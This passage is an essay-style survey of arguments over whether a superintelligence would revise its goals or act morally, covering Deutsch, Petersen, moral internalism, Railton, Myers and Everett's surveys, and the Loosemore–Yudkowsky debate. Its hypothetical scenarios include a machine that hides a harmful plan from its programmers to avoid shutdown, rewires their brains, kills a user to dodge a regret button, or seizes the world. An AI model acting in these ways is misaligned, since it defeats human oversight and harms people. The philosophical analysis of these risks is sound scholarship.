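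Only one of these exceptions, a final goal about one's own goals, lets a machine give up paperclips because it thinks something else is more worth wanting. People may have such goals. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Perhaps they already value becoming someone who loves in that way. Bostrom also suggests that people let their values drift because they often don't know exactly what those values are. The paperclip maximizer in the thought experiment knows exactly what its goal is, but a real machine might not.

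Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals and asks where such paths can end. If most machines keep the goals they start with, there are nearly as many endpoints as goals. There might instead be a single endpoint that every machine reaches, a moderate number of endpoints, or none. With a moderate number, developers would have less freedom to choose a machine's goal and would need to give it a starting goal close enough to a good endpoint for reflection to lead it there.

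### Deutsch's objection

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch argues that a mind with general intelligence has no permanent standard for judging its goals. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he believes people create them by guessing and then criticising their guesses. For example, someone who watches another person cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for. Most guesses are wrong at first, so a thinker must be able to come up with new ones, which a rule for weighing existing hypotheses can't do.

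Deutsch describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas, with no objective set in advance. "Objectives are ideas like any others," he writes. People invent them during the search and keep improving them.

According to Deutsch, every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining their attention more narrowly to lines of play that are likely to reach a fixed goal. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Deutsch means a machine that can think as people do, could also learn to win at chess. But it could also refuse to play, abandon a winning line for a more interesting one, or invent a new game. A chess program can't have such ideas, and Deutsch says this disability is the very means by which it plays. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch concluded that progress in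 AI is not progress in AGI.

Deutsch therefore thinks a machine that could never question its goal of making paperclips would not be general. He also thinks it would be less capable, because forcing a person's creativity into "a monomaniacal channel" makes that person worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, which a machine trying to take over the world would often face.

His evidence comes from prehistory. For hundreds of thousands of years, he argues, people had the mental capacity to innovate but hardly ever did, because each generation trained the next to fear any new behaviour. This misdirected creativity left people unable to solve unexpected problems, and it led to nothing like the scenario in which a superintelligence turns the planet into paperclips.

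Deutsch still says AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and that some would be criminals and some would rebel if enslaved. His remedy is to give them full human rights and raise them as members of an open society. He also says that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state, without running it, what it will never think. So nobody could prove in advance that a free AGI would not take up making paperclips, though it could later give up that goal.

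Part of Deutsch's argument is uncontroversial, since a machine that couldn't revise its instrumental goals would be hopeless at almost anything. But his argument also requires that a general intelligence be able to revise its final goals, and the chess program example doesn't show that. The chess program is narrow because it considers only chess. A paperclip maximizer could consider any idea, including the idea that paperclips are worthless, and its goal would determine only what it did with that idea.

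Deutsch could reply that criticising an idea means being willing to drop it, so a machine that never drops its goal isn't really criticising it. This seems right for theories, since a physicist who clings to a refuted one will make bad predictions. But wanting paperclips needn't distort any factual belief, as the example of the paperclip-buying aliens showed.

The example from prehistory doesn't fit well either, even if Deutsch has the history right. Those societies suppressed new behaviour of every kind, whereas a paperclip maximizer would adopt any new behaviour that led to more paperclips. Häggström compares its devotion to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for his next shot. He suggests that people are flexible about their goals because they are confused about what they want, not because they are more intelligent than such a machine. This is also a conjecture, but it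 explains the flexibility as well as Deutsch's account does.

Deutsch has since discussed what would convince him that a machine had general intelligence. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a hypothetical future model, GPT-8. According to Windows Central, Altman asked whether it would be enough if the model worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch answered, as quoted in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

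His later reply shows why the last part of the test matters. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", rather than mechanically turning motivations into actions or prompts into output. A model that solved quantum gravity because Altman told it to would have no such choice to explain.

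### Discoveries on assigned problems

If Deutsch is right that a fixed objective stifles creativity, machines should do badly on assigned problems that require new ideas. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, looked like such a problem. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said mathematicians were "pretty sure" a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

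On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four machine checks, including one with an independently written checker, found no errors.

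In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas that had already been combined in a simpler setting. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested, among other things, how long to make a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

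Williams reports that in September OpenAI had used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in fluid dynamics, and that a month later it released 706 significant results at once. The Riemann proof was therefore one of many successes, which spanned more than one company and more than one branch of mathematics.

These proofs are evidence against the claim that an objective set from outside prevents creative work. Deutsch can't easily dismiss them by treating mathematics as a special case, because he says in the interview *Deutsch Files III* that people create mathematical knowledge the same way they create knowledge of physics or psychology.

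He could say instead that a proof nobody understands is not an explanation. De Toffoli and Duede argue similarly in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. People do have a lot left to understand about this one. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the proof still rests on thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. But a machine can overcome an unforeseen difficulty before people understand how, and the danger from a paperclip maximizer wouldn't depend on whether we understood its plans.

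The proofs don't show that a mind with one permanent final goal can be creative. Claude was assigned the Riemann hypothesis, and solving an assigned problem isn't evidence of wanting the solution for its own sake. Williams recalls a scenario from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis cares about nothing else and turns the solar system into computing equipment. Claude's success doesn't show whether such a machine would be as inventive.

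Mathematics also has an unusually clear test of success, because Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". Deutsch is talking about searches that have no such test, such as deciding what is worth explaining. Williams raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

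It does extend to at least some theoretical physics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes unpublished research problems that the physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected. Each would take a leading physicist about a day, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of them. But physicists had chosen the problems and already knew the answers.

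Perhaps the missing ability is asking good questions. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recounts a fellow researcher's claim that AI can't be creative because no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replies that a mathematical question takes years to gain that prestige, and that the best models have been doing independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. This is a good answer to the demand for a famous question, but it leaves open whether a machine would choose a worthwhile problem if nobody gave it one.

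Failures would be hard to interpret too. If a model with an assigned problem came up with nothing new, that wouldn't show its objective had held it back, because the models that proved these theorems also had assigned problems. A direct test of Deutsch's claim would compare two otherwise similar systems, only one of which could revise its final goal. None of these results comes from such a comparison.

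### Petersen's argument from unfinished goals

A machine might also have to reason about its final goal because the goal is incomplete. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) points out that the instruction to maximise paperclips leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones that would snap at first use. It also leaves open whether an ordinary paperclip still counts once the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used one, into more paperclips. If a paperclip has to have some chance of being useful, a machine that maximises paperclips becomes much less threatening.

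Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that the machine would have to learn its final goal. This raises a problem Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine corrects its goal for a reason, that reason seems to depend on a deeper goal, which must have been its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

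He proposes that coherence can guide the machine without being a goal itself. People often start with a vague aim, such as happiness, and work out what it involves by making their beliefs and desires fit together. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, it is hard to say whether he has changed his final goal or found a better way to be happy.

Petersen treats one of the designs that Bostrom considers as an example of coherence reasoning. The machine has many candidate goals $U_1, U_2, \ldots$ and estimates how likely each is to be the right one. It then scores a possible world $w$ by a weighted average:

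$$\bar{U}(w) = \sum_i P(U_i \text{ is right} \mid w)\, U_i(w).$$

Its beliefs about the world affect the weights, and so affect what it aims at.

An average like this may not favour the sensible interpretation. Suppose the machine is 99 per cent sure that only usable paperclips count and 1 per cent sure that any paperclip counts. A world with people and $10^{12}$ usable paperclips scores $10^{12}$. A world with no people and $10^{20}$ useless paperclips scores $0.01 \times 10^{20} = 10^{18}$, a million times as much. Designers would have to get the weights and scales right, and Petersen admits it is a mystery how they could specify the standard for judging the candidate goals.

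Coherence alone does not make an agent ethical. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. He therefore adds an argument about personal identity. A coherent plan relies on the planner's future selves to carry it out. Because software can split and copy itself, a machine's future self is not sharply distinct from a separate descendant that continues its work. The machine should expect both to share its goal.

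Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the past. The machine is continuing the work of its human designers, so it should find out what its goal is by asking why they wanted paperclips. The designer might have been a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her first boss at an office supply store, but her goals grew out of other people's goals, so the machine will find no clear place to stop asking. It ends up looking for a goal that coheres with everyone's, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

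This step from the goal back to the designers' purpose is the least convincing part of the argument. Knowing where a goal came from doesn't commit anyone to the purpose behind it. People who know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it led to reproduction still use contraception. The designers' intentions would be excellent evidence of what they meant by "paperclip", but they would determine what the machine should aim at only if it already aimed to do what the designers meant.

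Petersen gives his conclusion only about a 30 per cent chance of being right, because it depends on several claims that are each plausible but less likely to all be true. For example, six independent claims that are each 82 per cent likely have about a 30 per cent chance of all being true.

Petersen's argument also covers only goals that a machine has to work out. Developers might specify a paperclip exactly, with a given alloy, shape and range of sizes. A superintelligence that maximised the number of such paperclips would have nothing left to learn about its goal, and Petersen says "we would still be in serious trouble". He is tempted by the idea that no superintelligence could have such a simple goal, perhaps because the wide range of means available to it would make the goal complex, but he doesn't rely on this.

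A machine might not need to work out a complicated goal either. A full description of someone's taste in food could fill a book, but they can still choose lunch without writing it. Training could leave a machine with preferences that are just as intricate and settled. Petersen considers training with several reward signals, and suggests that a machine would need coherence reasoning to balance them. But it could balance its own rewards without giving any weight to what people want.

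## Would knowing what is right make the machine do it?

Petersen's argument covers only goals that a machine still has to work out. But a machine with an exact and settled goal might also learn that killing people to make paperclips is wrong, and be moved to act against its goal. Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly. A superintelligence would presumably know more about right and wrong than anyone, so if Socrates was right, it would behave better than we do.

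### The argument from moral truth

Häggström and Dung both set out a modern version of this argument, though neither is persuaded by it:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. (This view is called moral realism.)
2. A superintelligence would know these truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right necessarily has some motivation to do it. (This is moral internalism. Externalists think that someone could make the judgement and feel no motivation at all.)
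4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

Moral realism alone doesn't guarantee that a machine would do what is right. Even if there are moral truths, just as there is a true distance from the earth to the moon, a machine might never discover them, or it might know them and ignore them, as people ignore the distance to the moon in most of their decisions. Internalism, the view that judging an act to be right brings some motivation to do it, is supposed to rule out the second possibility.

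Internalism is somewhat plausible in everyday cases. If someone says that everybody has a duty to give to famine relief, but feels no inclination at all to give when a collector holds out a tin, we may suspect that they didn't mean it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) makes only the cautious claim that moral judgements "typically motivate us, at least to some degree". To make a superintelligence safe, these judgements would have to motivate it every time, and strongly enough to outweigh its desire for paperclips. Häggström therefore uses a stronger version of internalism, in which any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth must act on it.

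He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it were true, he says, we would live in a "beautifully benign" world, whose laws allowed matter to form intelligent beings and guaranteed that the most intelligent of them would work for the good. This doesn't refute the argument, but it shows how much must be true for its premises to hold.

### Why a rational mind might give up paperclips

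People who find the argument convincing often start from examples such as Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He seems to be making a mistake, and they expect a much more intelligent mind to notice such mistakes in itself. They say a fully rational mind would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal.

They compare moral truths with mathematical ones. A machine capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus. Nobody can see or weigh a number, but people discover truths about numbers by thinking, and a machine could too. If people can also discover moral truths by thinking, it would be odd for a machine to master every other subject and fail at this one. They also draw a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured reasoning that helped people reproduce, but people went on to use it to criticise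 their own instincts, such as disgust at harmless things.

A machine without feelings might not know what pleasure is like. Defenders of the argument reply that it could still work out that pleasure is valuable, or look for a way to experience it, just as we would want to try an unfamiliar experience if many alien species told us it was the best thing in the universe. The machine might also care only about its own pleasure, but they think a rational mind would see nothing special about its own. Some clever people ignore the suffering of others, which defenders explain by saying that humans often fail to do what they have most reason to do. They say a fully rational machine would not fail in this way.

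The comparison with mathematics is of limited help. False beliefs about calculus lead to contradictions or to bridges that fall down, but bad values need not lead to either, as Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula shows. A mind that removed every inconsistency from its values could still end up with any of many consistent sets, including some horrible ones. Defenders of the comparison therefore have to say that reasoning also lets a mind see directly that suffering is bad. Perhaps people can see this, but they suffer, and mind suffering, long before they reason about it, so their ability to see it may not come from reasoning alone.

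"Fully rational" is also ambiguous. If it means reasoning consistently and choosing effective means, a superintelligence would come close to being fully rational, but that would not rule out its wanting only paperclips. If it means caring about whatever is really worth caring about, a fully rational mind could not want only paperclips, but we have no guarantee that a superintelligence would be fully rational in this sense.

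Some philosophers have tried to derive moral conduct from consistency alone, including Alan Gewirth, whose principle Myers and Everett (2026) mention in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* Roughly, he argued that every agent needs freedom and some well-being to pursue anything, so it must claim a right to them, and consistency then requires it to grant other agents the same right. The weak step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. A paperclip maximizer needs electricity, but it can stop people from cutting off the supply without believing that they would be wronging it.

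### How many philosophers accept the premises?

Dung takes his figures from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, 65.35 per cent accept or lean towards moral realism. The figures are 41.18 per cent for internalism and 44.80 per cent for externalism.

Multiplying the two percentages gives about 27 per cent, which would be the share who hold both views if realists were as likely as other metaethicists to be internalists. Dung thinks they are clearly less likely. One reason is that a realist may think moral judgements are beliefs about facts and agree with Hume that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, which implies that moral judgements alone cannot either. Without knowing how individuals answered, we can say only that the overlap is between 6.53 and 41.18 per cent, assuming the same people answered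 both questions.

A forum post, *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?*, looks at individual philosophers' public answers to an earlier PhilPapers survey. Among those with definite opinions on all the relevant questions, about a third accepted realism, internalism and cognitivism (the view that moral judgements state facts). The post counts the other two thirds as supporters of the orthogonality thesis. That doesn't follow, because someone can reject realism or internalism and still deny the thesis for other reasons. Someone can also accept all three views and still support the thesis, because they think some intelligent minds would never discover the moral truth. One commenter adds that many of the philosophers were probably thinking only of human beings when they answered.

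The survey question, as shown on PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* page, is just "internalism or externalism?" Of the 1,429 philosophers who answered, 41.01 per cent favoured internalism and 39.33 per cent externalism. Another 6.30 per cent found the question too unclear to answer, which is reasonable because versions of internalism differ greatly in strength.

In any case, the share of philosophers who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. To estimate how likely the premises are to hold together, we would need

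$$P(R \wedge K \wedge M) = P(R)\,P(K \mid R)\,P(M \mid R \wedge K),$$

where $R$ is realism, $K$ is the claim that a superintelligence would know the moral truth, and $M$ is strong internalism. Suppose someone gives realism 65 per cent, gives $K$ 80 per cent if realism is true, and gives strong internalism 30 per cent if both are true. They should then give the whole combination about 16 per cent.

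### The amoralist

Dung argues that the conclusion would not follow even if all the premises were true. His first point, discussed earlier, is that a machine could be brilliant at ethics and still have no goal except making paperclips.

People do sometimes change their goals after thinking about ethics, so he has to explain why a machine might not. He suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. Making paperclips could be such a drive for a machine. This isn't entirely convincing, since hunger strikers still feel hungry but act on their principles. He also suggests, more plausibly, that reflection might change people's goals but not a machine's, because people and machines are so different.

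An internalist will object that a machine that judged killing to be wrong would already have a motive not to kill. Dung answers by assuming that internalism is true in its strong form, with no exceptions, and asking what it implies about amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but are completely unmoved by it.

Imagine a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on promises and gives her friends wise advice. She has promised to visit a sick colleague, but someone invites her to a party the same evening. She says "I ought to visit him", explains exactly why, and goes to the party without any reluctance. An externalist will say that she judges that she ought to visit him but doesn't care, and is therefore a counterexample to internalism.

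Strong internalists can't describe her that way. They usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to visit her colleague. On an account that goes back to the philosopher R. M. Hare, she uses "ought" as if in inverted commas, to mean something like "what people call a duty". On another, she isn't fully competent with moral words, like someone blind from birth who has learned which things people call red.

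Externalists and internalists therefore both expect the professor to publish the paper and miss the visit. They disagree only about how to describe her state of mind. The same would be true of a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitating, turns everyone into paperclips. If strong internalism is true, the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement, but Dung calls this "not comforting" because everyone is still dead.

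His reply shows that the claim that a superintelligence would know the moral truth is ambiguous. If knowing it only requires answering moral questions correctly, a superintelligence would know it. But the machine might not be judging sincerely, so internalism would not apply. If knowledge also requires sincere judgement, internalism would apply, but correct answers would no longer show that the machine had moral knowledge. Müller and Cannon objected that the argument for catastrophe switches between two senses of "intelligence". The argument from moral truth seems to do the same with "know".

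A realist could answer that the professor is missing a fact, and that a superintelligence wouldn't miss facts. Perhaps nobody can fully grasp how bad suffering is without wanting to prevent it. Dung denies that her failure has anything to do with intelligence and says she lacks the motivation. The realist can dispute this, but should then explain what the missing fact would help her do. The professor already predicts how disappointed her colleague will be, knows what people will think of her, and can defend the duty to keep promises against every objection. If she is missing a fact, a machine could miss it too and plan just as well. Such a machine would be no less dangerous if we declined to call it superintelligent.

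### Weaker forms of internalism

Many philosophers think strong internalism goes too far. A severely depressed woman may judge that she ought to ring her mother and feel no motivation to do it, and it seems wrong to insist that she can't have meant it. Dung describes a weaker view, conditional internalism, on which a moral judgement necessarily motivates a person only if she meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational.

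"Psychologically normal" presumably means normal for a human being, in which case the principle doesn't apply to machines. "Practically rational" is ambiguous in the way we have already seen. If it requires only skill in choosing means, the professor is practically rational, and she is as much of a problem for this view as for strong internalism. If it requires responding properly to moral reasons, a superintelligence might not be practically rational.

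On other internalist views, moral judgements always motivate, but stronger motives can win out. A machine could then resemble Bostrom's smoker, who wants to quit but lights another cigarette. The most plausible versions of internalism therefore give the least reason to trust a machine to do what it judges right.

### What the moral truth might require

Even if the argument works and a superintelligence does whatever is right, Häggström points out that this might not save us. Bostrom discusses the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which everyone should produce the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering. A machine that followed it would have strong reason to convert matter into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the machine would kill us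 for our atoms, much as a paperclip maximizer would.

Dung says that if our extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Müller and Cannon think it would then be odd to speak of a "risk". Bostrom suggests a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, becomes hedonium (matter arranged to produce pleasure), but people keep the Milky Way. However, designers could impose this compromise only on a machine that would depart from the moral truth, and no such machine could exist if every superintelligence had to follow that truth.

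### Railton's argument from learning

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Peter Railton (2020) suggests that ethical learning and general learning depend on each other, which he calls a "root connection". He contrasts this with a design in which developers could add ethical sensitivity to a finished intelligence, or remove it, without loss. His suggestion does not rest on internalism.

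Railton draws on research about infants, and thinks general-purpose statistical learning can explain much of what they do. Psychologists once thought children must be born with a special module for grammar, reasoning that they hear too little speech to learn a language from it. Infants begin to pick speech out from other sounds in the first weeks of life, and by nine months they can work out people's goals from their behaviour.

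Other people matter more to an infant than anything else around it, so it needs to predict what they will do. It will predict badly if it assumes that everyone wants what it wants and knows what it knows. It gradually forms a picture of other minds that isn't centred on itself, much as a foraging animal learns a map that works from any starting point. By three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or causes harm. Ethical sensitivity might therefore grow out of ordinary learning about the world, without a separate moral module.

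Railton also cites research showing that psychopaths, popularly imagined as coolly rational, have serious deficits in attention, in impulse control, and in foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves as well as others. "Machiavellian" personalities are a harder case for him, because they can be quite intelligent and succeed for a long time by exploiting other people. He replies that they live off communities they couldn't have built. In trust games, where players do better if they can rely on each other, such people are more likely to choose the selfish strategy, and no known human community mostly plays that way. Similarly, a fleet of self-driving cars that shared its data would learn to drive safely much faster than if each car kept its data to gain an advantage.

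The evidence from infants supports only part of this. A machine has to model what people want to predict them, but it can do this without giving those wants any weight, as a con artist does when he studies his victims. The argument from communities has a similar gap, because a superintelligence could share everything it learned with copies of itself and never need the trust of humans.

Railton suggests that we might bargain with very capable machines as we bargain with governments and corporations, which also have goals of their own and no unified consciousness. That could work as long as we had something that served the machines' goals. According to Kiener's *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, Railton is mainly concerned with the partially intelligent systems we already have rather than superintelligence, and his proposal suits those systems better.

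As Dung notes, Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so the orthogonality thesis could still be true. But if moral learning and general learning are entangled, superintelligent systems would tend to be moral unless something went wrong. That tendency would badly weaken the argument for catastrophe.

Myers and Everett cite research on current AI systems in which more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, as we would expect if Railton is right. But developers also put great effort into training these models to behave well. Myers and Everett say that highly capable models that never had such training, or whose later training undid it, do not show the same moral alignment.

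This counts against a simple link between ability and good behaviour, but Railton's claim is about how abilities develop. A model whose safety training is removed has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing about what people owe each other. It might stay intelligent after the change, just as an adult who turns cruel can still do algebra. A better test would train two similar systems from scratch and give only one the chance to learn to consider other people's interests. If the one without that chance did just as well at engineering and at working with people, that would be strong evidence against Railton's claim.

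### Do people expect intelligent machines to be moral?

Many people seem to assume that intelligence brings morality. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in total, and published their plans before collecting the data. Four were pilot studies. In the five main studies, British participants read about and then rated either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI.

In Study 1a, 695 people read that experts had found Tom or OmegaAI to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants rated Tom and OmegaAI as more moral when they were described as highly intelligent, and intelligence accounted for about 11 per cent of the relevant variation in the ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.11). In Study 1b, 739 people rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough that greatly increased either intelligence or morality. When intelligence increased,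 morality ratings rose by about 0.9 points more for OmegaAI than for Tom on a seven-point scale.

These participants might only have meant that a more intelligent machine would understand morality better, which is reasonable to expect. The later studies therefore defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goal one is pursuing, and separated moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and justifying actions) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair).

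In Study 2a, with 353 participants, high intelligence raised ratings of competence (partial eta squared of 0.50) much more than ratings of motivation (0.16). Study 2b, with 362 participants, again described a sudden increase in intelligence. Ratings of moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. Trust rose by 1.05 standard deviations for OmegaAI but hardly changed for Tom.

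Study 3 asked 365 people directly how much a leap from very low intelligence to superintelligence would change each quality. The table gives the average expected increase in standard deviations:

| Quality | OmegaAI | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

So people expected a more intelligent machine to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Both can be true, since a surgeon can do more good than a first-aider and also more harm. But the results for danger varied. Some of the pilots also found that participants rated more intelligent AI as more dangerous, while Studies 1a and 2a found no effect for AI, and Study 2b found weak evidence of a slight decrease (0.17 standard deviations).

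The comparison with very low intelligence may explain some of the rise in moral motivation. People may think that a very unintelligent machine has no motives, good or bad. If so, making it intelligent would raise its score for wanting to help, but might also raise a score for wanting to deceive, which the main studies did not measure. The participants rated imaginary characters from short descriptions, so their answers may not predict how they would treat a real system.

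Myers and Everett accept that people may be roughly right to infer morality from intelligence in the AI systems they use today, because developers train capable models to behave well. They worry that people who credit intelligence for this good behaviour will see less need for the training that produces it.

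## Would it misunderstand its instructions, or understand and not care?

A machine could be safe without knowing or caring what is right, as long as it did what its makers meant. Many people think a superintelligence would almost certainly do so. They argue that anything able to outwit humanity would have to be very good at working out what people want, so it would be strange if it took "make people happy" as permission to drug them.

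The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has discussed this puzzle as the "singularity paradox" (the singularity is a supposed future point at which machine intelligence quickly surpasses ours). The paradox is that people fear superintelligent machines will be too stupid to have common sense.

An earlier exchange shows why the fear can look silly. Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence whose goal depended on a neural network that recognised smiling human faces. The network might also accept a tiny picture of a smiley, so the machine could best meet its goal by filling the galaxy with molecule-sized smileys. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied in 2006 that this machine is supposedly intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

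### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore turns this reaction into an argument that the machines in such stories are "logically incoherent". In one story, from the psychologist Gary Marcus, a machine programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. In another, from MIRI, a machine with the goal of maximising happiness rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

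If a person proposed either plan, we would think they had gone mad. Loosemore asks why the same proposal is supposed to be compatible with superintelligence. His answer is that the storytellers assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", on which a machine that has reached a conclusion never considers that the reasoning behind it might be faulty. He argues that no superintelligence could live with this doctrine:

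1. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are vague at the edges, its knowledge goes out of date, and it often has to cut a search short.
2. It would also know that its builders can make mistakes in its design.
3. When the programmers protest that they never meant anything like the dopamine drip, their protest is strong evidence of such a mistake.
4. If the machine goes ahead anyway, it knows that it is fallible but acts as if it were infallible.

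Loosemore expects that a real machine would notice this conflict and modify itself to remove it, which would probably make it safer. He also asks why a machine that couldn't notice the conflict would go wrong only over the drip. A system that ignored plain evidence of its own errors, he argues, would have done so throughout its development and would never have become superintelligent.

He blames the stories on an old picture of AI as a logic engine that reasons from explicit statements, including a statement of its goal. He prefers a design in which a huge number of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so that no single statement decides what the system does. He points out that nobody has built a logic engine with human-level general intelligence, while about seven billion human minds already work in something like the way he prefers.

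### Why understanding is not enough

The usual reply is that understanding an intention is a matter of belief, and that acting on it takes a goal that points to it. Suppose a machine gives each possible action $a$ the score

$$\sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(s),$$

where $P(s \mid a)$ is how likely it thinks outcome $s$ would be after that action, and $U(s)$ is how much it values that outcome. Everything it understands about people goes into $P$. It will correctly predict that its makers would be horrified by the drip. But their horror lowers the score only if $U$ gives some weight to what they meant, or if they might switch the machine off. If the machine cares only about being switched off, its understanding gives it a reason to hide the plan.

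People can understand what an instruction is meant to achieve without caring about that aim. A tax adviser, for example, may know exactly what parliament meant by a law and use that knowledge to find a loophole.

Loosemore's contradiction disappears once we specify what counts as an error. A machine that knows it may be wrong has a reason to check its conclusions against some standard. If its goal is to maximise dopamine, that goal is the standard, and the plan will pass however often the machine checks its chemistry. The machine can also believe, correctly, that its programmers made a mistake when they gave it that goal. That belief is consistent with believing that the plan achieves the goal, so the machine has no inconsistency to correct.

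If the goal were to do what the programmers meant, their protest would be excellent evidence that the plan was wrong, and Loosemore is right that it would be absurd for a superintelligence to ignore it. He describes a machine that believes benevolence might involve forcing people to do something violently against their will. That would be a bizarre mistake, but the machine in the reply doesn't make it. It may understand benevolence perfectly and be pursuing a different goal.

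He also asks why the machine didn't fail earlier. While a machine is weak, the best way for it to get smiles may be to please people, which is also what its makers intended. It acts against their intention only when it has the power to get smiles some other way. This is why Yudkowsky's smiley machine works well in development and becomes catastrophic after it is more intelligent than its programmers, even though it reasons well throughout.

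### Asking the programmers first

Loosemore also suggests that designers could add checking code, which would compare each plan with what the programmers say they want and stop the machine if they did not match. Yudkowsky agreed that something like this would be an extremely good idea, but warned that if a machine's goal was to satisfy the programmers, the easiest way to achieve it might be to rewire their brains.

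Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* makes the same point with a mindless device that brings about whatever future its user specifies. For safety, the device has a regret button and avoids any future in which the user presses it. As the user starts to reach for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him. He never pressed the button, so the device has met its specification. Yudkowsky later explained that the story was about what a superintelligence would have to value, not what it could understand.

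Loosemore finds the brain-rewiring plan ridiculous, because a machine that has to ask before it acts would have asked before rewiring anyone. He says Yudkowsky assumes, without saying so, that efficiency matters more to the machine than anything else, and that designers could rank efficiency lower.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks disaster is inevitable. A machine that cared about what its programmers would say if nobody had tampered with them would have no reason to tamper with them. But getting a machine to care about that is harder than changing the order of a list. Clear and misleading explanations can both change a programmer's mind, so the designers would need to specify which kinds of influence are allowed. Loosemore has described a safe machine that people might build, but he hasn't shown that an unsafe one is impossible.

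### The stories that the objection defeats

The objection does defeat stories in which a machine causes a catastrophe by misreading its instructions. In one version, which Loosemore discusses, a genie follows instructions precisely and literally. A superintelligence trying to do what people meant would not take a figure of speech literally or mistake a drawing of a smile for happiness.

It also partly undermines the older account of how a machine would get its goal. Earlier writers often assumed that people would have to write the goal in code before the machine could understand them, so any mistake would be locked in. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, first train a neural network on an enormous amount of human writing, from which it learns a great deal about what people mean. They then train it to act on what users mean. A chatbot asked to shorten an email, for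 example, doesn't return a blank page, even though a blank page would satisfy the literal request.

Some critics therefore think the distinction between understanding and caring has become an excuse. People used to say it would be hard to make a machine follow human intentions, but hundreds of millions of people now use machines every day that seem to follow them. These systems do what users want as well as predict it.

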